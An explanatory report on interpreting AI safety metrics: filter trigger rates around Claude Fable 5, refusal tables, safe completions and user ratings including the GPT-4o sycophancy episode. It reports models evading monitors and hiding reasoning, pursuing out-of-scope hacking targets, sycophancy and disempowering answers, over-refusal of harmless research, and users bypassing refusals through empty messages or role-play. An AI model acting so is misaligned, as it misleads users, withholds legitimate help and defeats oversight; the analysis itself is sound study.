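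The two rates that Cunningham and colleagues report are for the same system. A first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage, which clears over 99% of them. If a dashboard switched from counting final verdicts to counting first-stage alerts, its rate would rise about a hundredfold.

Anthropic has also published rates per session, which depend on session length. If each request has a 0.5% chance of triggering a filter, independently of the others, a session of ten requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one trigger, and a session of twenty has a 9.5% chance. If users start giving the model longer jobs, the session rate will rise even though the chance per request hasn't changed.

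### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

The filter trigger rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed several times in the model's first months because the company changed the filters. Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same weights with some filters lifted for a small group of approved organisations.

Fable's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a rival. When a filter triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The company set the filters cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

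Another safeguard, which covered requests about developing frontier language models, at first reduced Fable's helpfulness without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic promised that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, in statements quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anyone counting fallbacks would have seen a new category appear that week. Anthropic also explained that people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be more robust than an invisible one, which can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. The visible version may therefore have flagged more harmless requests than the hidden one.

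On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable came back with this filter on July 1.

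A chart of cybersecurity fallbacks would have shown a few days of data, a gap of more than two weeks, and then a higher level, even though the mix of coding work was the same. Without a note about the filter, an analyst might have attributed the increase to the users or the model.

Anthropic also explained that so many harmless requests trigger the filters because it deliberately sets them to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one is less likely to get through. This "safety margin" was much wider for Fable than at any earlier launch.

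In August the rate for biology moved the other way. At launch the filter had blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's "constitution", the written rules on what to allow and block, with advice from internal and external experts. It then retrained the filter on new data produced from these rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms would now mostly get an answer from Fable, while questions on virology or toxicology still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

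Anthropic said the new biology filter would reach its own apps and developer platform first, then other companies' cloud platforms. During such a rollout, trigger rates for the same model differ by platform. An analyst who knows the rollout dates can use the platforms still on the old filter to estimate what would have happened without the change.

In September, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, in *Made with Fable 5.1* to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write code that exploits them. The model's weights, the filter and the definition of a forbidden request all changed with this release, so the lower count can't show whether the model behaves any better.

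Filters also tend to get stricter as models become more capable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, biology questions don't trigger fallbacks in Opus 5, but its successor, Opus 5.5, has biology filters similar to Fable's because it is better at biology. A customer who upgrades will see fallbacks on biology requests that used to go through, even if the model's values haven't changed.

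### Content the user did not type

Request filters check more than the user's message. Anthropic notes that its checks cover all of the model's input, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains attack code, the filter may fire even though the request was innocent. So the trigger rate can rise because the company turned on web search by default, which is a change to the software around the model.

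When a model works as an agent, it also chooses much of what it reads. A new version that opens more files before fixing a bug gives the request filter more text to check, so the filter may trigger more often even if users' requests haven't changed. That increase reflects the model's thoroughness, which has little to do with its values. If the company logs whether flagged text came from the user, a file, a tool or memory, it can count these cases separately.

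A single flagged passage can also cause several triggers, because it stays in the conversation and may set off the filter again if the user switches back to Fable after a fallback. Counting conversations with at least one trigger avoids this but brings back the problem of session length.

### The same filters on different questions

Independent testers found out how strongly Fable's fallback rate depends on the questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) collected their results from the period around the launch:

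- Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its index of ten tests, mostly on science questions.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Fable's safeguards refused 9%.
- On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks for agents, the figure was about 35%.
- Vals AI found that nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions triggered a refusal.

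Anthropic's average for real sessions was under 5%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some count tasks and others count questions or sessions, and a long task gives a filter more chances to trigger. But differences in counting can't explain a range from under 5% to almost 100%.

This makes the overall rate very sensitive to the mix of users. Suppose the filter triggers on every biology or cybersecurity question and on 2% of everything else. If those questions grow from 3% to 5% of traffic, the trigger rate rises from 4.9% to 6.9%.

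Segmenting by topic only partly helps, because the mix of users within a topic can change. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons filter raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on Claude.ai traffic as a whole, so "chemistry" would be a sensible segment. But the filter's rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and forbid purifying restricted chemicals, and a professional's harmless questions are likely to be closer to what is forbidden than a pupil's. If professional chemists replaced school pupils in the segment, its trigger rate would probably rise.

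Two filters calibrated to the same refusal rate on public data can still refuse at different rates on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set an older pair of filters and a newer single filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On production traffic, the older pair refused 0.073% and the newer filter 0.038%. A company comparing those live rates could wrongly conclude that misuse had fallen by about half.

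Fallbacks can also distort other measurements. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Vals AI scored Fable at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and at 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself, so an analyst who reads only the answers would attribute Opus's answers, including any harmful ones, to Fable.

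### After a launch or a news story

People change what they ask when a model is in the news. Some are curious to see the filter trigger. Others want to defeat it, and Anthropic has invited a few of them to try. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic also opened a programme on the bug-bounty site HackerOne for researchers who find ways around its cybersecurity filters. Probing therefore increased in the same week that the filter became more sensitive, and both changes would raise the trigger rate.

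A few people can change the trigger rate. The testers Cunningham and colleagues recruited to attack their final system made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly 114 an hour. At a trigger rate of 0.05%, a service that handles a million requests a day has 500 triggers. One person who worked at the testers' pace and was blocked nearly every time would double that day's count in under five hours.

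Counting accounts as well as requests therefore helps. Curiosity after a news story should produce many accounts with one or two triggers each, while a determined attacker should produce one account with hundreds. Organised attackers can make these cases harder to tell apart by using many accounts, and Anthropic describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake ones. Banning the accounts with the most triggers makes the rate fall again.

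Users also learn to avoid the filter. Anthropic advises people whose request was blocked to edit the message and try again. At first this adds requests, some of which trigger the filter again. Later the rate may drop because people have found wording that gets through or have given up. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research, and biologists who take that advice lower Fable's trigger rate. Charging for blocked requests can also lower the rate. Anthropic does this in some categories, and says the purpose is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

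A successful new attack is the hardest case to interpret. Its wording gets past the request filter, so flagged requests stay level or fall while flagged answers rise. A model that had become more willing to do harm would produce the same pattern. The best way to tell the two apart is usually to compare the requests that led to the flagged answers. If most of them use the same template, somebody has probably found a trick and shared it, and the weakness may have been in the model all along.

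### When a trigger rate is evidence about the model

A change in a trigger rate is evidence about the model if the company has compared answers, used the same filter version and threshold for both rates, and stayed within one segment. Segments should be defined partly by the user's level of access. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals fewer filter-based refusals, and it has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky. If the company approves a thousand new security professionals, the overall rate changes even if the model doesn't.

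Filters that watch the model's own actions come closest to measuring the model alone. OpenAI runs monitors on Astra that check its reasoning and tool use for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. OpenAI hopes to align future models so well that these monitors never trigger, which would not be a sensible goal for a filter on users' requests. It also expects some false alarms, including on long tasks with no obvious link to security.

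OpenAI has used such flags to compare two models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of the coding product Codex. Because both models faced the same tasks, a change in users can't explain the difference.

Some of the drop in flags might come from the monitor catching a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. Other tests suggest that much of the improvement is real. When OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting target outside the assignment, Sol went after the target in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

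A filter's trigger rate can fall because the model is giving fewer bad answers or because the filter is missing more of them, so the company also has to check answers that the filter did not flag. Suppose a chatbot gives 6 bad answers per thousand and its filter catches half of them. If the filter's sensitivity drops to a third, flags fall from 3 to 2 per thousand even though the model has not improved. Bad answers among the unflagged ones rise from about 3 to 4 per thousand. In a random sample of 50,000 unflagged answers, that is a rise from about 150 to 200, which is large enough to notice.

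A sample of that size would probably contain no cases of something as rare as help with a chemical weapon. A two-stage filter makes the search easier. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage flagged about 5.5% of traffic as suspicious and the second stage cleared nearly all of it. Many of the missed cases are therefore likely to be among the exchanges that the second stage cleared. The company can sample those exchanges heavily and weight the results accordingly. It still needs a smaller sample of the other 94.5%, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

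## Reading refusals by type of request

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Because the model writes it, a refusal is more direct evidence of the model's behaviour than a filter trigger. But a single refusal rate for all traffic is hard to interpret, because it depends on both how many people make harmful requests and how the model responds to those requests.

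Suppose 2% of requests are harmful at first. The model refuses 90% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones. Some months later, 4% of requests are harmful and the model refuses only half of them.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, share of traffic | 2% | 4% |
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 50% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 1% |
| Overall refusal rate | 2.8% | 3.0% |
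| Harmful requests answered, share of traffic | 0.2% | 2% |

The refusal rate on the dashboard barely changes while harmful answers rise tenfold, because two changes nearly cancel out. The extra harmful requests alone would have raised the rate to 4.6%, and the model's laxer behaviour alone would have lowered it to 2.0%.

Reading only the refusals doesn't reveal the problem either, because the share that involves harmful requests barely changes, from 65% at first to 68% later. The evidence is in the harmful requests that the model answered.

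The overall refusal rate can also change a lot while the model version stays the same. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied refusals by 15 models in public chat logs. In the largest samples, each from a single dated version, the overall rate tripled during the months of collection.

Comparing models by a single overall refusal rate is just as misleading. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each in three variants: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one about a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of all prompts, but it refused the harmless variants (92%) almost as often as the riskiest (95%). Grok 4.20 refused only 46% overall but separated the variants best, refusing 3% of the harmless ones and 82% of the riskiest.

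### Kinds of refusal

It is more useful to look at the refusal mix, meaning how refusals divide among types of request and types of reply. Four kinds are worth separating:

- Required refusals, where the developer's principles tell the model to decline, for example when someone wants help poisoning a neighbour's dog.
- Refusals of harmless requests, often called over-refusals, for example when a programmer asks how to "kill" a process and the model objects to the violence.
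- Refusals for lack of ability, for example when a text-only model declines to make a video.
- Partial or redirected answers, where the model does some of the task or offers something safer instead.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) studies refusals in public training datasets and proposes 16 categories, divided into what a model should not do and what it cannot do. The "should not" group covers matters such as privacy, the law and dangerous information, while the "cannot" group covers missing skills, missing information and requests that make no sense. The categories overlap. For example, a text-only model asked for a gory picture has both kinds of reason to decline, so a grader should be able to record more than one category.

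One of the "should not" categories covers requests that the system prompt forbids. If a cooking site's system prompt rules out tax questions, an assistant that declines one is following the site's instructions, but a grader who can't see the system prompt will count this as an over-refusal.

More recent taxonomies describe the reply in more detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, record what the model did, what reason it gave and how it worded the reply. They judge the action by what the model delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. When they gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, 77% of the responses failed to do the task, 17% did it fully and 4% did it partly. Safety filters blocked the remaining 2%.

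The wording of refusals matters mainly because it changes so much over time. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues compared, those from early 2024 apologised in over 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0–4%. A company that counted refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" would have recorded a sharp drop in refusals, even if its models refused just as often.

Refusals for lack of ability are weak evidence about a model's values, but they can be common. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 programming conversations from WildChat and found that 30.7% contained at least one statement such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access to". When users wanted something other than text, the share was 62.9%. If the company connects an image generator, many of these refusals will disappear without any change in the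 model's weights.

A fall in ability refusals can also be a bad sign, because the model may have started making things up instead. Users' approval won't show whether it has. *When AI Says “I Am Unable to Answer”* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. But more refusals aren't necessarily better. The paper cites a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of made-up answers but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

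### Labelling the request without seeing the reply

To tell a required refusal from an over-refusal, a grader has to judge the request, preferably without seeing the reply. A grader who has read "I can't help with that" may take the refusal as a sign that the request was harmful. If a new version of the model refused more harmless questions, a grader who made this mistake would report more harmful requests and miss the over-refusals.

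Von Recum and colleagues formalise the same separation as two functions. The first takes the system prompt, the conversation and the reply, and returns whether a refusal occurred. The second takes only the system prompt and the conversation, and returns whether a refusal should occur. They leave out the second task because it involves ethical judgements that vary with culture and law. A company has to do this task, but it can use its own written principles as the standard.

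The company cuts off each sampled conversation after the user's request, and one grader labels the request. A second grader also sees the reply and labels only what the model did. Neither grader should know which model version produced the conversation. Earlier turns may still contain a refusal that influences the first grader, so it helps to report results separately for requests that open a conversation.

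False alarms distort these labels just as they distort filter counts. If the grader mislabels 1% of harmless requests as harmful, the refusal rate for requests labelled harmful at the start of the example appears to be 61% instead of 90%, because the model answers nearly all the mislabelled ones. If harmful requests then double and the model doesn't change, the apparent rate rises to 73%, as if the model had become stricter. People therefore need to check a sample of the requests labelled harmful.

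Most disagreements over how to label replies concern soft refusals, such as "I can't do that, but here is something related". In Kireyev's data, two AI judges agreed on 89% of first replies, but the count of refusals by GPT-4o-mini in ordinary traffic fell from 978 to 339 when the second judge's labels replaced the main ones. Li and colleagues' AI judge matched human labels on 95 of 100 replies when it sorted them into full, partial and no compliance, but only 83% of the time when it judged whether a refusal had also supplied a useful alternative.

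The company also needs a fixed rule for replies its judges disagree on. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how often a model's refusal of a harmless prompt could change when the prompt was repeated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 1.1% to 29.1% depending on how the study treated disputed replies. Changing the rule from one month to the next could easily affect the results more than a change in the model would.

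### Safe completions: fewer refusals under a new policy

In the example, refusals of harmful requests fell because the model got worse. They can also fall because the developer decided a safe partial answer is better than a refusal. OpenAI made this change with GPT-5 in 2025, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes.

OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse, so the response depended heavily on how the request was worded. When a user asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a firework charge from a distance, OpenAI's o3 gave the full electrical specification. It refused when the same request sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give specific figures even for the neutral version, and instead offered general guidance on safety standards and certified equipment.

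The new training judges the reply instead. Models first learn from examples with three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that offers an alternative. Reinforcement learning then gives each reply a score:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe reply has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A flat refusal has a safety score of 1 but hardly helps. If its helpfulness is 0.1, its reward is also 0.1. A refusal that offers a good alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and get a reward of 0.6.

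OpenAI also changed its written policy. The old rule was to refuse requests that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The model is now supposed to consider whether its reply would make harm materially easier. It may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse someone who states a clear intention to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four replies per model to each prompt. An AI grader saw only the prompt and labelled the user's intent as benign, malicious or dual-use. Dual-use means that the purpose is unclear and the information could serve a benign or a malicious one. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too.

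In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activities. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

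These grades depend partly on OpenAI's own policy, which had just changed. Human reviewers provide a useful check because they didn't see the policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%; the rest were ties. In the controlled pair, the share of safe replies was 90% with safe completions and 87% with refusal training.

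The number of flat refusals could therefore fall after such a change with no loss of safety. It could also rise for some requests, such as the neutral firework question that o3 had answered in full. GPT-5's reply to that question opens by apologizing that it can't help with the details, so one grader might call it a refusal and another a partial answer.

A change of policy therefore calls for regrading old and new conversations, just as a change of grader does. Otherwise the same question about car thieves may count as a request to refuse one month and one to answer in general terms the next.

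### Building and reading the table

A refusal table has a row for each type of request and a column for each type of reply, with a separate table for each model version. Every cell holds a count and its share of the row. The counts show whether users are asking for different things, and the shares show how the model treats each type of request. Blocks from a safety filter need their own column.

| Type of request | Reply the principles call for | Change that suggests a regression |
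|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal, with a safe alternative where possible | More full answers, or more partial answers that include dangerous details |
| Dual-use | General answer without dangerous details | More full answers with such details, or more flat refusals |
| Harmless | Full answer | More refusals, or more answers that leave things out |
| Beyond the system's abilities | Plain statement of the limit | More made-up answers, or more false claims of inability |

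Partial answers to harmful requests need a second check, because some are safe completions and others leak harmful information. Suppose refusals of harmful requests fall from 90% to 50%. The model has regressed if the other 40 points have become full answers, but probably not if they have become general advice that wouldn't help anyone do harm. The company should therefore split the partial column by whether the reply includes anything the policy forbids.

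Replacing the table with an average harm score is also a mistake. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer default refusals than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model gave more. The study's harm scale placed refusals in its lowest category, so a model could improve its score by refusing more often.

Weidener and colleagues provide a real example of the table. They gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same prompts, five times each, and measured how often each version refused.

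| Version | Harmless variants | Dangerous microbes | Riskiest variants | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% |

Most of the increase in Opus 4.7's overall refusals came from harmless variants. Refusals of the riskiest variants were already at 100%, so the overall column could wrongly suggest that the model had become more careful about dangerous biology. Of the 23 prompts that only the newest version usually refused, 21 were harmless. This is a regression by the standard of helping legitimate researchers. Even the riskiest variants described legitimate research, so whether refusing all of them is right depends on the developer's policy.

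But the table can't show that the weights changed. Weidener and colleagues counted filter blocks as refusals, and 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, for safety policy. This suggests that the refusals were standard messages more than case-by-case judgements. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the results to the whole route by which customers reach the model, including any filters. A stricter filter released alongside Opus 4.7 could have produced the same jump.

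### People who ask again

Many users respond to a refusal by asking again, so one person can produce several refusals. Kireyev examined what people wrote after the model refused their first request. Of the messages that contained text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for example by asking the model to play a character. Only 6.5% of messages after an answer used such tactics. The logs come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so ordinary customers may well be less persistent.

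Repeated attempts can considerably inflate the number of refusals. If 60% of refused users try again each time and the model refuses 80% of the new attempts, each original refusal leads to almost one more on average. A more prominent "try again" button could therefore increase refusals even if the model and what people want stay the same.

A user can get past a refusal by sending an empty message, which makes the model produce another reply. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. In a spot check, the reply to an empty message often contained what the model had just refused to provide.

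Persistence also makes the refusal rate per request a poor measure of who gets harmful content. If each attempt at a harmful request independently has a 90% chance of being refused, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts probably aren't independent. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* repeated each refused harmless prompt four more times and found that the first refusal usually held, though exceptions were fairly common.

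It's better to treat all of a user's attempts to get the same content as one episode, including attempts in a new conversation if privacy rules allow the company to link them. The table then records the reply to the first attempt, which is the fairest basis for comparing versions. A separate figure records how many episodes ended with the user getting the content. If that figure rises while refusals of first attempts stay level, either the model gives in more easily or users have become more persistent. The number of attempts per episode helps distinguish the two.

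Some people leave after a refusal. To measure this, Kireyev compared nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In about half of the samples large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. A stricter model may therefore receive fewer follow-up requests of the kind it refuses, which would lower its overall refusal rate.

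## Reading ratings, complaints and other user reactions

Users react to answers by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, writing to the company, posting screenshots, or becoming irritated as the conversation goes on. These reactions are easy to collect and can reveal failures that nobody had thought to count. But they mainly show whether people were pleased, and a model can get worse in ways that please them more, as OpenAI learned in April 2025.

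### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

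Before release, the new version did well in offline tests, which run a model on stored questions, and in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

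Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for it, so the testers had only an impression to set against good metrics, and the company launched the update.

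The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Vocal users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. A chart of flattery for those few days would therefore reflect new weights, a new system prompt, and a return to older weights.

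The older version was also a flawed baseline. It dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. A company that compared the April model only with the March one would have underestimated how much the model had changed over the spring.

### Why approval can rise with a regression

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because training had made answers that earn a thumbs-up more likely, and the test relied partly on counting thumbs-ups. Good results were therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

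Experiments suggest that people tend to like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A button for liking an answer may therefore give a different result from a question about whether the answer helped.

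Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for the same assistants. They used GPT-5.4-mini unmodified and with three different sets of instructions: put accuracy above agreement, be mildly sycophantic, or be strongly sycophantic. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing for other, often wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first got 82% right, the unmodified model 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. In two further studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions and 198 got feedback on emails they had written.

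Participants found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the unmodified and strongly sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a small difference. People writing an email also put less pressure on the model than the test did. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot could become far more willing to abandon correct answers without its ratings changing much, and that its ratings might fall if the company fixed the problem.

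OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the new model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and that outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. An analyst who used complaints to measure misalignment would have concluded that April's update improved the model, at least during the A/B test, and that the August replacement made it worse.

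The remedy is to sample answers from both arms of an A/B test and grade them for sycophancy, and to read thumbs-up conversations as well as thumbs-down ones. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over concerns about the model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

### Disempowerment and approval on Claude

Anthropic found a similar problem in live conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

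Suppose someone asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude confirms it after hearing only one side, the user may come to believe something false. If Claude tells the user to put self-protection above communication, that priority may replace one the user really holds. If Claude writes an angry message and the user sends it unchanged, the user may have done something they wouldn't otherwise have done.

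A single conversation rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to these outcomes. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three types. The researchers separately looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

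| Type | What counts as severe | Severe cases | Approval when there is potential | Approval once it appears actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

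Each type of severe case occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, while mild cases occurred in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50. Rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The grader's ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time. This is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as a success. The screening step also dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture without high precision.

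The approval columns come from a different sample, of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, across topics. When users appeared to have acted on Claude's words, approval fell below average for value judgements and actions. It stayed high for reality distortion, probably because users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them didn't know the beliefs were false.

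Approval fell after people acted partly because of how the study identified those cases. Expressions of regret were among the main signs that someone had acted on a distortion, and people who express regret will tend to rate a conversation poorly. The higher approval also doesn't prove that users liked the disempowering part, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. But the ratings gave little warning of these conversations.

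Ratings do the most damage when a company trains on them directly. Companies often train with a preference model instead, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one at Anthropic on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model therefore offered little protection against disempowerment, though it didn't strongly favour it as raw thumbs ratings might.

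### Who rates and who complains

Very few people rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of a programming assistant called Cider Chat had rated about 0.6% of turns, and that 2% of conversations contained a rating. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than users with a neutral opinion.

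To see how this affects a trend, suppose that satisfied raters always click thumbs-up and dissatisfied raters always click thumbs-down. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy the user, a the chance that a satisfied user rates the answer, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Then:

thumbs-up share = (q × a) / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

| What happened | q | a | b | Thumbs up and down per 10,000 answers | Thumbs-up share |
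|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 1% | 3% | 90 and 30 | 75% |
| More answers satisfy users | 94% | 1% | 3% | 94 and 18 | 84% |
| Satisfied users rate more often | 90% | 1.75% | 3% | 158 and 30 | 84% |
| Dissatisfied users rate less often | 90% | 1% | 1.7% | 90 and 17 | 84% |

The share of thumbs-ups rises to 84% in all three cases, but satisfaction improves in only one. Counting thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs separately, per 10,000 answers, shows when satisfied users have started to rate more often. It can't distinguish better answers from dissatisfied users who have stopped rating, because the counts are almost the same (94 thumbs-ups and 18 thumbs-downs in the first case, 90 and 17 in the second).

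Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this problem, because with two counts and three unknowns, many combinations fit equally well. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the same problem within each topic. It cites a real product for which raw ratings suggested that 34% of answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. In the formula above, a gap that large means dissatisfied users were more than nine times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating.

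Morandi and Viswanathan use software to group conversations by topic, then weight each topic by its share of all traffic instead of its share of ratings. They also use a statistical model that includes rough expectations about how often people give each kind of rating. On simulated feedback, where the true quality was known, their method was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average and 22 to 33 for similar models without those expectations. Even an error of 4 points could hide many of the month-to-month changes a company would want to detect.

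Asking a random sample of users for a rating helps, though some will ignore the request. The company then has to keep asking in the same way. If it replaces a passive button with a pop-up, different people will answer, and the new ratings won't be comparable with the old ones.

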